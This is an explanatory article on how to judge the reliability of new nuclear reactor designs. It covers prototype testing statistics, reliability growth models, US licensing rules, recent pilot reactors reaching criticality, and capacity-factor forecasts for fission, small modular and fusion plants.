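The Idaho prototype removed most of the doubt about size and layout, because pipes that fitted there would also fit in the submarine *Nautilus* in Connecticut, and crews could train on the same controls. The trouble came from ordinary corrosion. Nobody had understood how badly hot water would corrode the metal cladding around the fuel, and work on the problem led to the zirconium alloys that most water-cooled reactors still use. *Nautilus* was ready for its first sea trials in January 1955, according to the programme's official history,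 *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974).

General Electric's sodium-cooled prototype at West Milton, New York, had leaking superheaters, which are heat exchangers that raise steam above its boiling point. Staff had to bypass them to finish the trial run. USS *Seawolf*, the submarine with the matching plant, had the same fault. Its crew also bypassed the superheaters, and for several years it couldn't exceed 60% power. The Navy eventually replaced the plant with a pressurized water reactor and, according to Davis, never considered sodium again.

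Both prototypes exposed faults that calculations had missed, but a prototype helps most when engineers have its results before they build the next plant. Building a ship alongside its prototype saves years if the design is sound, but any fault in the design ends up in both, as happened with the Navy's *Seawolf*.

The Navy had good reason to prefer its water-cooled plant for submarines. Its experience is weaker evidence about sodium-cooled reactors in general, because the Navy compared only one design of each kind and the fault was in the steam equipment. EBR-II's steam generators later ran for thirty years without a leak. The Navy's choice also gave water-cooled reactors an early lead in operating experience, because its next project, a pressurized water reactor for an aircraft carrier, became the civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania.

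### How much trouble-free running is enough

A prototype that runs for a year without a failure sounds reliable, but it might just have been lucky. If failures happen at random at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of having none in *T* years is:

Chance of no failures = e^(−*λT*)

This chance is 5% when *λT* is very nearly 3. Any rate above 3/*T* would therefore have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 3/*T* the 95% upper limit on the rate. Showing that a design fails less than once a year takes three reactor-years without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in twenty years takes sixty. If failures occur during the test, it must run longer to show the same limit.

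| Failures during the test | 95% upper limit on failures per year | Reactor-years to show fewer than one a year | Reactor-years to show fewer than one in twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *T* | 3.0 | 60 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *T* | 4.7 | 95 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *T* | 6.3 | 126 |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ *T* | 7.8 | 155 |

A prototype can provide useful evidence about routine trips, which happen about once a year at American reactors, but very little about the long outages that do most harm to a new design's record. For example, ruling out a fault that stops a plant once every ten years on average takes thirty years without such a fault, because a plant with that fault rate would still have a 5% chance of running that long without one. EBR-II's steam generators barely meet that standard for leaks.

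Such a test is also hard for a good design to pass. A reactor that fails once every twenty years on average has only a 5% chance of running for sixty years without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would have to fail only about once every 270 years on average.

Developers can collect running time faster by testing components. Twenty identical pumps running for three years provide sixty pump-years, and they cost far less than twenty reactors. For equipment that has to work on demand, the same rule applies to the number of attempts. If a control rod drive works 300 times out of 300, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 in 100.

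But none of those twenty pumps is more than three years old at the end of the test. The 3/*T* rule assumes a constant failure rate, so its estimate doesn't account for a seal that lasts four years and then fails. Testing more pumps for the same three years would make the estimate for young pumps more precise but provide no evidence about older ones.

An analyst who has relevant earlier data can combine it with the new test by Bayesian updating. After ten failure-free pump-years, the 3/*T* rule gives an upper limit of 0.3 failures a year. Updating the weak prior from the earlier pump example, one failure in ten pump-years, with the same test gives an upper limit of 0.15. The prior has the same effect here as ten more failure-free years, so the lower figure can be trusted only to the extent that the old pumps resemble the new one.

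### When fixing faults justifies expecting fewer

Developers often object that this arithmetic is too harsh because they fix each fault as they find it. Engineers call the resulting improvement reliability growth. In the early 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, studied failure records from several machines under development, including aircraft generators and a jet engine. When Duane plotted the average failure rate against total running time, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to a straight line. In the model named after Duane:

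Total failures after *T* years = *K* × *T*^(1 − *α*)

Current failures per year = (1 − *α*) × *K* × *T*^(−*α*)

*K* is the number of failures in the first year of running, and *α* is how quickly the design improves. If *α* is zero, the failure rate never changes. In real development programmes *α* is usually between 0.2 and 0.6, and the higher values come from teams that investigate every failure. The table shows the effect of *α* on a prototype that fails ten times in its first year.

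| *α* | Current failures per year after 1 year | After 5 years | Running years until the rate is one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 5.8 | about 33,000 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 88 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 10 |

Several prototypes can share the running years if all of them receive each fix. The model's forecast depends almost entirely on *α*, which a developer can't know before testing begins. The formula also has no lower limit, so it predicts improvement forever. Improvement at real plants levels off, as the learning curves from the 1970s assume, because random breakdowns and wear remain after engineers have removed the design faults.

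A simple check is whether failures really became less frequent during the test. If the rate was constant, the failures should be spread evenly, and their average date should be near the middle of the test. The Laplace test measures how far it is from the middle:

*U* = (average failure time − *T*/2) ÷ (*T* × √(1 ÷ 12*n*))

Here *n* is the number of failures. Suppose a prototype runs for 48 months and fails in months 1, 3, 6, 11, 20 and 34. The average failure time is 12.5 months, so *U* is −2.0. A constant failure rate would give a result that low only about 2% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of improvement. With only three failures, in months 5, 12 and 30, *U* is −1.0. A constant rate would give a result that low about 15% of the time, so the evidence of improvement is weak.

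The cause of each failure matters as well. If a pump seal fails because the designer chose the wrong material, changing the material should prevent the same failure from happening again. Fitting another seal of the same kind repairs the pump but leaves the design flaw in place. A fix can also create a new fault, so the modified pump needs more running time.

Some developers delete a failure from the record once they have fixed its cause. Suppose a prototype has three failures in three years and engineers correct all three. Deleting them makes the upper limit on the failure rate appear to be one a year instead of 2.6. The true rate may well be lower than the full record suggests, but developers can show that only by running the prototype for longer after the fixes.

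Improvement at one plant does not always carry over to the next. BN-800, for example, at first performed no better than BN-600 had at the same age. A larger plant with different fuel can have new faults even when its designers have corrected the old ones.

### What US regulators accept instead of a prototype

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't require a developer to build a prototype before selling a new kind of reactor. The relevant rule, 10 CFR 50.43(e), applies to designs that differ significantly from light-water reactors licensed before 1997, or that use new safety methods, such as passive cooling. It appears in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, under *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*.

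Under this rule, developers can use analysis, tests, operating experience or a combination of these to show that each safety feature works. Those who do this must also show that the features work acceptably together, and provide enough data to check their computer models for normal operation and accidents. Alternatively, developers can test a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. In both cases the evidence must cover an "equilibrium core", which a reactor reaches after several refuellings, when its mix of new and partly used fuel stays about the same from cycle to cycle.

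The eCFR defines a "prototype plant" more strictly than everyday usage does, requiring it to be similar to the standard plant "in all features and size". A small test reactor therefore can't serve as the legal prototype for a much larger plant, although its results can support the developer's analysis. The AP1000 had no such prototype. Westinghouse relied on analysis and scaled test rigs, and the first full-size AP1000s were commercial plants.

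Since 29 April 2026, developers have been able to use a newer framework, Part 53, instead of the older rules, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Under eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), they can rely on a similar mixture of analysis, tests, prototypes and experience. They have to consider conditions over the plant's whole lifetime, qualify the materials in important safety equipment for the equipment's design life, and evaluate ageing, fatigue, chemical reactions and radiation damage.

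These requirements cover some causes of poor output, but the regulator is judging safety. Under Part 53, a plant's main safety function is to limit the release of radioactive material. One criterion is that a person at the site boundary would receive no more than 250 millisieverts of radiation in any two hours after an accidental release begins. In Part 53, "reliability" mostly means the chance that safety equipment will work when needed. A licence is therefore good evidence that a plant will be safe, but only weak evidence that it will often be running.

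In October 2026 the commission finalized a rule that also lets developers use results from demonstration reactors authorized by the Department of Energy or the Department of War as evidence (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Developers must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety at the commercial plant. A buyer interested in output would also want to know about other differences, such as those in the turbine, the refuelling method and the planned maintenance schedule.

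### The pilot programme and what criticality proves

The Department of Energy's Reactor Pilot Program is meant to produce such demonstrations quickly. In August 2025 the department selected 11 projects. According to Nuclear News' *The progress so far* (2025), the aim was for three reactors to reach criticality by 4 July 2026 under the department's authorization, without a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence. Criticality is the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, with each split nucleus causing, on average, one more to split.

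Antares reached criticality with its Mark-0 reactor on 4 June. Valar Atomics followed later that month with Ward 250, which it had built on an empty site in Utah in nine months. Deployable Energy's Unity was third, on 30 June, but it belonged to a related initiative, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Aalo Atomics was fourth, on 4 July. The department's announcement calls Aalo's reactor Aalo-X, while World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026) calls it the company's Critical Test Reactor. Oklo's Groves reactor in Texas was fifth, in August.

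Other projects were further behind. By August, Deep Fission's underground reactor had only received approval of its safety design, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). None of the reactors appears to have generated electricity by mid-November.

At least two of the five tests, Mark-0's and Unity's, were at "zero power", meaning the chain reaction released almost no energy. John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, said of the Mark-0 result, "This is not electricity generation. It is not full-power operation" (Patel, 2026, *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*). He also called the result proof that the system works and the basis for every later step.

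Engineers can use a zero-power test to check their calculations of how much fuel a chain reaction needs and what effect the control rods have. Antares, founded in 2023, has also shown that it can obtain fuel, get through a safety review and assemble a core, which is real evidence of competence for such a new firm.

But the fuel stays almost cold during the criticality test, so the test provides no evidence about removing heat at full power, making steam or surviving years of radiation. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Celebrates First Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026) describes the test as confirming that the reactor "can operate safely", which overstates the result if it means operation at power. Neutron physics also caused none of the 13 large losses counted among first-of-a-kind plants, so reaching criticality removes a risk that was already fairly small.

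Antares had also run an electrically heated prototype at full thermal power for more than six months. This test is more relevant to reliability because it tests the equipment that carries heat away. But even if nothing broke, the 3/*T* rule gives an upper limit of about six failures a year, and electric heaters cause no radiation damage.

Operating Groves should provide better evidence. The Department of Energy cleared it for unrestricted operation in November, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). Oklo plans to use it to train staff and test the reliability of control rod drives. Some of this experience may help with Aurora, the fast reactor Oklo hopes to sell for power. But Groves is a test reactor for making isotopes, so it can't show how often Aurora's cooling system or turbine will stop.

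Antares designed its Mark-1 to produce electricity, so it is closer to what a buyer needs than a zero-power reactor is. It was still under review in late October, according to *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1* (Patel, 2026). Once it starts, its operators can begin recording forced outages, repair times and output, none of which a zero-power reactor can provide.

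## Forecasting a new design's reliability from past reactors

A buyer who has studied a developer's tests and calculations still has to choose a capacity factor for the financial plan. American utilities faced the same choice in the 1960s, when nobody had run a large commercial reactor for long. Enough time has passed to compare their forecasts with how the reactors performed.

### The 80% forecast

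Suppliers and utilities expected about 80%. Louis Roddis, the president of New York's Consolidated Edison, said in 1972 that most of the economic studies utilities relied on when they decided to go nuclear had assumed at least that much. Forecasts for single plants were sometimes higher, such as 83% for Oyster Creek in New Jersey.

In the year to November 1976, American reactors had an average capacity factor of 57%, and those above 600 MW averaged 54%. The gap between forecast and actual performance did not close quickly. Komanoff, who had broken down the fleet's lost output in 1976, later listed the lifetime capacity factors of 62 reactors up to June 1980. His article was reprinted in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Potential Displacement of Oil by Nuclear Energy and Coal in Electric Utilities* (1981). The reactors averaged 60%. Only one, Point Beach-2 in Wisconsin,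 had reached 80%, and Oyster Creek was at 62.5% after 11 years. These figures are slightly high because they leave out the reactors' first months of operation.

US agencies lowered their forecasts only after reactors' actual results had fallen. The Atomic Energy Commission assumed 75% in 1974, one of its successors assumed 72% in 1976, and the Department of Energy assumed 65% in 1982.

Some critics made more accurate forecasts by starting from the plants' records. An article in RAIN (1977), an Oregon environmental magazine, predicted a capacity factor of 55% for new 1,150 MW reactors. The critic who wrote it had spent two years studying operating data and found that reactors under 800 MW had averaged 64% through 1976, and larger ones only 50%. *Capacity Factor Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (Du and Parsons, 2010) reports that the American fleet's capacity factor was still 58% in 1985, so for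 the first eight years the critic's forecast was far closer than the industry's.

Komanoff went further in the 1980 article, doubting that the industry would reach even its reduced goal of 65% to 70% and suggesting that capacity factors might be "destined to fall rather than rise". He had sensible reasons, since new reactors were larger, regulators were ordering more changes after Three Mile Island, and another accident could shut down many plants. The median capacity factor stayed near 60% for a few years, but it had reached almost 90% by 2000–2002. The pessimists had described the 1970s accurately, but they assumed its conditions would continue and did not foresee the improvements in training, maintenance and refuelling that followed.

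Whether the optimists or the pessimists were closer over a plant's whole life depends on how much the timing of the output matters. A reactor that started up in 1976 and matched the American median for 40 years, assuming 85% for 1997–99, when the median was still rising, would have had an average capacity factor of 78%, very close to the industry's forecast of 80%. But the owner has to repay loans, so early output is worth more. If the value of output falls by 7% a year, the weighted average is only 69%, about halfway between the forecast and the 57% that reactors were achieving in 1976.

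### Starting from a group of past cases

The critics were using a simple form of reference-class forecasting. A forecaster picks a group of similar past cases and starts from the average and spread of their outcomes. The forecaster then adjusts for differences in the new case, but only where there is evidence that they matter. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the method in 1979 because people planning a project tend to concentrate on its details and neglect how similar projects went.

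Unlike an availability model, the record of past plants includes losses that nobody foresaw. But the forecaster has to decide which past plants are similar to the new design, and that choice can affect the forecast more than anything else.

*Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (Komanoff, 1985) argued that forecasters of construction costs should likewise check their estimates against the costs of finished plants, and that anyone who expects future plants to do much better should have to justify it fully. In 1977, for example, the Department of Energy estimated that reactors finished in 1986 would cost $1.1 billion per 1,000 MW. The actual cost was about twice that, even after adjusting for differences in inflation and interest rates.

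The article also describes a subtler mistake by Lewis Perl, a consultant to utilities, who estimated the trend in reactor costs from both finished plants and plants still under construction, using the utilities' own estimates for the unfinished ones. When Perl used only finished plants, every version of the trend rose steeply. With the estimates included, it seemed that future costs might level off or even fall. Komanoff often testified against the utilities, so the article's suggestions about Perl's motives deserve some caution, but the statistical objection is sound. A reliability forecast has the same problem if its reference class includes design targets, because it is then based partly on what designers hope for.

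### Forty years of commercial reactors

Du and Parsons, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the most detailed forecast of this kind. They used the yearly capacity factors in the IAEA's PRIS database for 1969–2010 to count how often reactors moved from one level to another. For example, they recorded the next year's capacity factor for every reactor that had run at 70% in a given year.

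These counts give the probability of moving from any capacity factor *i* this year to any capacity factor *j* next year. A forecast for a new reactor starts with the spread of first-year results and applies the probabilities again for each later year:

Chance of *j* next year = sum over all *i* of [chance of *i* this year × (1 − *θ*ᵢ) × *φ*ᵢⱼ]

Here *φ*ᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from level *i* to level *j* if the reactor stays open, and *θ*ᵢ is the probability that a reactor at level *i* closes for good. Some levels have few observations, so Du and Parsons fitted smooth curves to the counts. The table shows some of the fitted values.

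| Capacity factor this year (%) | Expected next year (%) | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 31 |
| 30 | 50 | 23 |
| 50 | 60 | 19 |
| 70 | 71 | 16 |
| 90 | 85 | 13 |

A reactor usually performs better after a bad year and slightly worse after a very good one. Performance is also much harder to predict for weak reactors than for strong ones.

On these probabilities, a new reactor has an average capacity factor of 54% in its first year, 64% in its second, 70% in its third and 73% in its fourth. It then levels off at 77% until the reactor closes. The standard deviation falls from 31 percentage points in the first year to 20. If later output is discounted at 7% a year, as before, the average over 40 years is about 73%. Investors' plans at the time typically assumed 85% or more.

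Even the 77% estimate is on the high side because of some of the researchers' choices. Reactors that produced nothing in one year averaged only 21% in the next, but the fitted curve gives 38%. Of 41 permanent closures, the model counts only 13 as premature. It also treats a reactor idle for four years or more as voluntarily closed, and as a new reactor if it restarted, so the estimate leaves out most of Browns Ferry-1's 22 years without output. Du and Parsons acknowledge that their approach probably understates the risk of early closure.

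### How the choice of class changes the answer

Du and Parsons repeated the calculation for different groups of reactors.

| Reference class | Long-run capacity factor (%) |
|---|---|
| All countries, 1969–2010 | 77 |
| All countries, before 2000 | 72 |
| All countries, from 2000 | just above 90 |
| United States, before 2000 | 71 |
| United States, from 2000 | 91 |
| Japan, before 2000 | 72 |
| Japan, from 2000 | 62 |

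The American and Japanese averages were almost the same before 2000. Afterwards they were 29 percentage points apart, even though the Japanese data end before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. A forecaster in 1999 could not have told from the earlier averages which country would improve. Du and Parsons point out that an American investor who relies on the later US average of 91% has to assume both that the American improvements are permanent and that problems like Japan's can't happen in the United States.

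The worldwide figure for the years from 2000 looks too high. The median capacity factor in the full database never exceeded 85.4% in those years, so the fitted curves probably overstate the long-run level. Du and Parsons found that reactors in this group took longer to reach their long-run level. When the two gave early output more weight, the gain over the base case shrank from 13 points to 6, equivalent to a long-run figure of 83%. That is more believable, and close to the 83.7% that the world's running reactors averaged in 2025.

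The study is least useful for the designs that are hardest to judge. Du and Parsons left out all reactors under 300 MW and all unusual types, which cut the sample from 542 reactors to 428. Most of the reactors under 300 MW were experiments or demonstrations, and many of the others belonged to types that companies no longer build commercially, such as Britain's gas-cooled reactors and the Soviet RBMK. Leaving them out makes sense for someone buying a large water-cooled plant, but it also removes the fast reactors and high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, which are the past reactors most similar to many new designs.

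Average capacity factors also leave out plants that never operated commercially, such as Shoreham on Long Island. These plants have no capacity factor, but investors still paid for them. If one plant in ten ended this way and the others averaged 77%, the average for all the plants investors had paid for would be 69%.

### One reactor, three forecasts

Suppose a company wants to build a 300 MW sodium-cooled reactor, the first of its design. Loan repayments, staff and other fixed costs come to $190 million a year, however much the plant runs. The fixed cost of each unit of electricity is:

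Fixed cost per MWh = yearly fixed cost ÷ (capacity in MW × 8,760 × capacity factor)

This is $80 per megawatt-hour (MWh) at a capacity factor of 90% and $120 at 60%. The next table applies the formula to three possible reference classes.

| Reference class | Capacity factor (%) | Fixed cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| American plants since 2000 | 91 | $79 |
| Commercial plants worldwide, with early output weighted more | 73 | $99 |
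| Four sodium-cooled power plants | 38 | $190 |

The American class is the least suitable. It consists of water-cooled reactors, most of them decades old, run by experienced staff with plentiful spare parts. The company's plant might eventually match them, but its lenders will want repayment long before then. The commercial class at least includes the difficult early years, although all its reactors are also water-cooled.

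The sodium-cooled plants resemble the new design most, but none of them performed near their 38% average. BN-600 and BN-800 averaged about 71%, while Superphénix and Monju averaged about 4%, which suggests a roughly even chance of a fairly good plant or a very poor one. Including EBR-II at the level of its better years would raise the average to about 45%.

A forecaster might reasonably combine the second and third classes, because the turbine hall resembles those at other plants but the sodium systems don't. Equal weights give about 56%, or $129 per MWh. The data don't establish that equal weights are right, so the forecaster should show the result for each class as well as the combined figure.

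### Changing the forecast as evidence arrives

Test results should move the forecast, but by how much depends on whether a bad design could have passed the same test. If the four sodium-cooled plants are the starting point, the odds that the new design is sound are even, or 1 to 1. The odds form of Bayesian updating then gives:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the design is sound ÷ chance of the result if it is flawed)

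Suppose the developer runs a full-size steam generator for three years without a leak. The forecaster judges that a sound design would pass this test 90% of the time. A flawed one would pass 60% of the time, because its flaw might be in another part or take longer to appear. The odds that the design is sound rise to 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance.

The plant then opens and averages 70% over its first two years. The forecaster thinks half of sound designs would do that well, but only a tenth of flawed ones would. This result multiplies the odds that the design is sound by five, to 7.5 to 1.

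| Evidence so far | Chance that the design is sound | Expected capacity factor | Fixed cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sodium-cooled plants | 50% | 38% | $190 |
| Steam generator test | 60% | 45% | $161 |
| Two years of operation | 88% | 64% | $113 |

Two good years of operation change the forecast much more than three years of testing, because a flawed plant is less likely to get through them. But the last row depends heavily on a guess about how many flawed designs could run well for two years. If 30% could, the expected capacity factor would be 52% instead of 64%. Taishan 1 had fuel wear after a good start, so this possibility is worth taking seriously.

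For a proven type of reactor, the transition probabilities give a quicker way to forecast the next year's performance. If two reactors run at 50% and 90% of capacity one year, Du and Parsons would expect them to run at 60% and 85% the next. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 25, so a little over 60% of it carries over, and the rest reflects luck or temporary trouble.

A weakness of this rule is that the model uses only the most recent year. It would make the same forecast for a reactor with one bad year after ten good ones as for one that has always been bad. Earlier research had found lasting differences between reactors, so a forecaster with several years of data should use all of it.

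### What planners assume for small reactors

Small modular reactors are usually defined as units of up to 300 MW that can be partly assembled in a factory, so almost all of them would fall outside Du and Parsons's sample. The two simulations of a plant with twelve small modules gave capacity factors of 94.0% and 96.6%, both higher than the average for any large national fleet.

Recent small reactors have a very short and much worse operating record. *Akademik Lomonosov*'s two reactors had an average lifetime availability of about 63% at the end of 2024, and HTR-PM's capacity factor over 2024 and 2025 was about 30%. *Akademik Lomonosov* floats in the Arctic and HTR-PM is a gas-cooled demonstration plant, so neither closely matches a water-cooled module on land. But *Akademik Lomonosov*'s reactors are the closest small water-cooled examples, and a forecast about 30 percentage points above their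 availability needs strong evidence.

In older American data, smaller plants did better than large ones. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the eight Westinghouse reactors under 600 MW averaged 72%, while the 13 above 800 MW averaged 46%, according to Komanoff's article in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce record. The smaller reactors were older, but Komanoff found that age explained only a fraction of the gap. However, even the smaller reactors were several times the size of most proposed modules, and size made no clear difference in later worldwide data. The comparison shows how badly large new reactors could perform in the 1970s, but it is weaker evidence that a module would do well today.

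Developers often quote figures for an "nth-of-a-kind" plant, meaning one built after the company has had practice. Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Too cheap to meter*, a review of fusion costs, remark that advocates of small modular reactors rely on these figures without saying what *n* is. Their objection concerns cost, but it applies equally to reliability, because the buyer of the second plant can't count on the capacity factor that the developer expects from the twentieth.

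### What planners assume for fusion

Fusion plants would release energy by joining light atoms. None has supplied commercial power, so every capacity factor in a fusion study is an assumption. Böhnlein and colleagues collected cost data from 56 studies published between 1975 and 2024, most of which assumed capacity factors between 65% and 90%.

For magnetic confinement, in which magnets hold the hot fuel in place, the review uses a median of 75% for both the first plant and the tenth. The studies expected the first plant to run well from the start, so they expected experience to make later plants cheaper but hardly any more reliable. Commercial fission plants averaged 54% in their first year, even though most of them were copies or close variants of earlier plants.

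The evidence for other fusion designs is no better. Assumed capacity factors for plants that compress fuel pellets, usually with lasers, ranged from 50% to 92%. For a third group, which combines magnets with compression, the assumed figure was about 90%, and the review found no detailed technical justification for it. The review left out designs that run in pulses because they would lower the average and are unlikely to be commercial. But according to the review, tokamaks, the ring-shaped magnetic design that most of the studies cover, can currently run only in pulses, so leaving out pulsed designs makes the collected figures somewhat better than current tokamak technology supports.

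Böhnlein and colleagues conclude that fusion cost studies are generally too optimistic, but their cost simulation keeps the capacity factor fixed. Their median estimate for a first magnetic fusion plant is $207 per MWh in 2018 dollars. Only about $10 of that varies with output, so lowering the capacity factor from 75% to 50% would raise the total to about $305.

Mulder, Melese and Lopes Cardozo (2021), in *Plant Efficiency*, think a capacity factor of 50% is a reasonable expectation for early commercial fusion plants. They list four reasons for running below full power: following demand, operating cautiously, brief maintenance, and imperfect conditions in the fuel. They would consider a 10% loss from each a success, which would leave about 65%. They note that designers of DEMO, a planned European demonstration plant, have assumed only 20% to 30%, and that fission plants were below 50% in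 1970. The 50% estimate takes account of fission's early performance, but it rests on judgement. It also counts following demand as a loss, though that isn't a failure of the plant.

The 50% estimate leaves out long shutdowns for replacing worn parts. Those would stop the plant for 20% to 30% of the time, and applying the 50% to the remaining time lowers the overall figure to between 35% and 40%.

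Fusion plants also have a problem that fission plants largely avoid. Their magnets, pumps and heating systems would use a large share of the plant's own electricity, and most of that consumption continues when output drops. If *χ* is average output before subtracting this consumption, as a share of the maximum, and *f* is the consumption as a share of the same maximum, then:

Net output as a share of maximum net output = (*χ* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

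Mulder and colleagues expect *f* to be between 0.4 and 0.6 in early plants. With *χ* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.4, the plant would deliver 17% of its maximum net output between long shutdowns, or about 12% to 13% once those shutdowns are counted. With *f* at 0.5, it would deliver nothing. A moderate shortfall in reliability could therefore leave such a plant with almost no electricity to sell.

### Planning a grid with borrowed outage records

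Grid planners also need to forecast when reactors that don't exist yet will fail. *Modeling Robust Energy Systems Considering Weather Uncertainty and Nuclear Power Failures* (Forghani, Kan and colleagues, 2025) models an electricity system covering Sweden, Denmark, Germany, Poland, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, with projected demand for 2050 and between 36 and 62 reactors of 1,000 MW each. To represent failures at these reactors, the model uses records from six existing Swedish reactors, divided into 60 twelve-month samples.

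The researchers first designed a system that allowed for good and bad weather years but ignored unplanned nuclear outages. They then tested it against 41 years of weather. The system failed to meet demand at some point in 7 of those years when the test left out unplanned outages, and in 14 when it included them. Including them also raised the average shortfall from 7 to 18 gigawatt-hours a year.

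Planning for the failures from the start produced system designs with no shortfall. The safest of these designs cost €304 million a year, or 0.6%, more than the cheapest. In this model, most of the added protection against reactor failures came from gas plants, and the amount of nuclear capacity barely changed.

Forghani and colleagues warn that outages at Swedish reactors may not be representative of outages at future plants, and that some may have happened because the Swedish fleet was ageing. New plants could therefore do better, but they could also do worse in their early years, when commercial reactors have usually performed poorly.

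The model also leaves out shared faults, which is a more serious gap. It draws each reactor's outages separately and uses those draws to limit how many reactors can be off at once. A fault that stopped a dozen identical reactors for months would probably exceed that limit, even though the researchers mention France's 2022 outages as a reason for their work. A fleet of 50 new reactors of one design would be exposed to that risk, so 0.6% probably understates the cost of protecting a grid that depends on them.

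### The case for expecting better

Developers can fairly object that a new reactor will not repeat the history of Superphénix. Its operators would start with training methods, maintenance systems and failure reports that nobody had in the 1970s. Recent water-cooled designs support this. Taishan 1, Olkiluoto 3, Sanmen 1 and Haiyang 1 have averaged about 79% since commercial operation began, although the periods differ. The older commercial reactors in Du and Parsons's data averaged about 67% over their first five years. The four recent plants share two designs, so they amount to little more than two independent cases, but they are still a good reason to start a forecast for a new water-cooled reactor above the historical average.

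The argument is weaker for other coolants. BN-800 averaged about 67% in its first eight full years, a little below the roughly 70% that historical data would suggest for a water-cooled reactor. HTR-PM, which also followed an earlier reactor of the same type, has done much worse.

Developers also argue that simpler designs have fewer parts to break. The time a plant loses to breakdowns is roughly:

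Lost time = number of parts × failures per part × repair time

Halving the number of parts halves the loss if the other two terms stay the same, but they may not. The AP1000's sealed coolant pumps need fewer supporting parts but are hard to repair in place, as Sanmen 2's owner found. Sanmen 1 and Haiyang 1 have still run at about 90%, so simplicity may well have helped. A buyer considering an unbuilt design should ask how long each major repair would take as well as how many parts the designer has removed.

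The argument for building several small units is partly right. Suppose a company can build either one 300 MW reactor or four 75 MW reactors, and each reactor is available 90% of the time.

| | One large reactor | Four small reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Average availability | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that all capacity is available | 90% | 66% |
| Chance that no capacity is available | 10% | 0.01% |

If the small reactors fail independently, a complete loss of power is very unlikely, which is valuable to a hospital or an isolated town. Having several units makes the plant's supply steadier but doesn't raise its average output, so it doesn't by itself justify assuming a higher capacity factor.

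An owner can reduce the financial risk of a design flaw by building several units one at a time. After running the first of four reactors for a few years, the owner can correct its faults in the other three, or cancel them after spending perhaps a third of the total budget. Building all four together removes that protection. *Akademik Lomonosov* and HTR-PM each started with a pair of small reactors, and in both cases the second reactor came too soon after the first to benefit from much experience with it.
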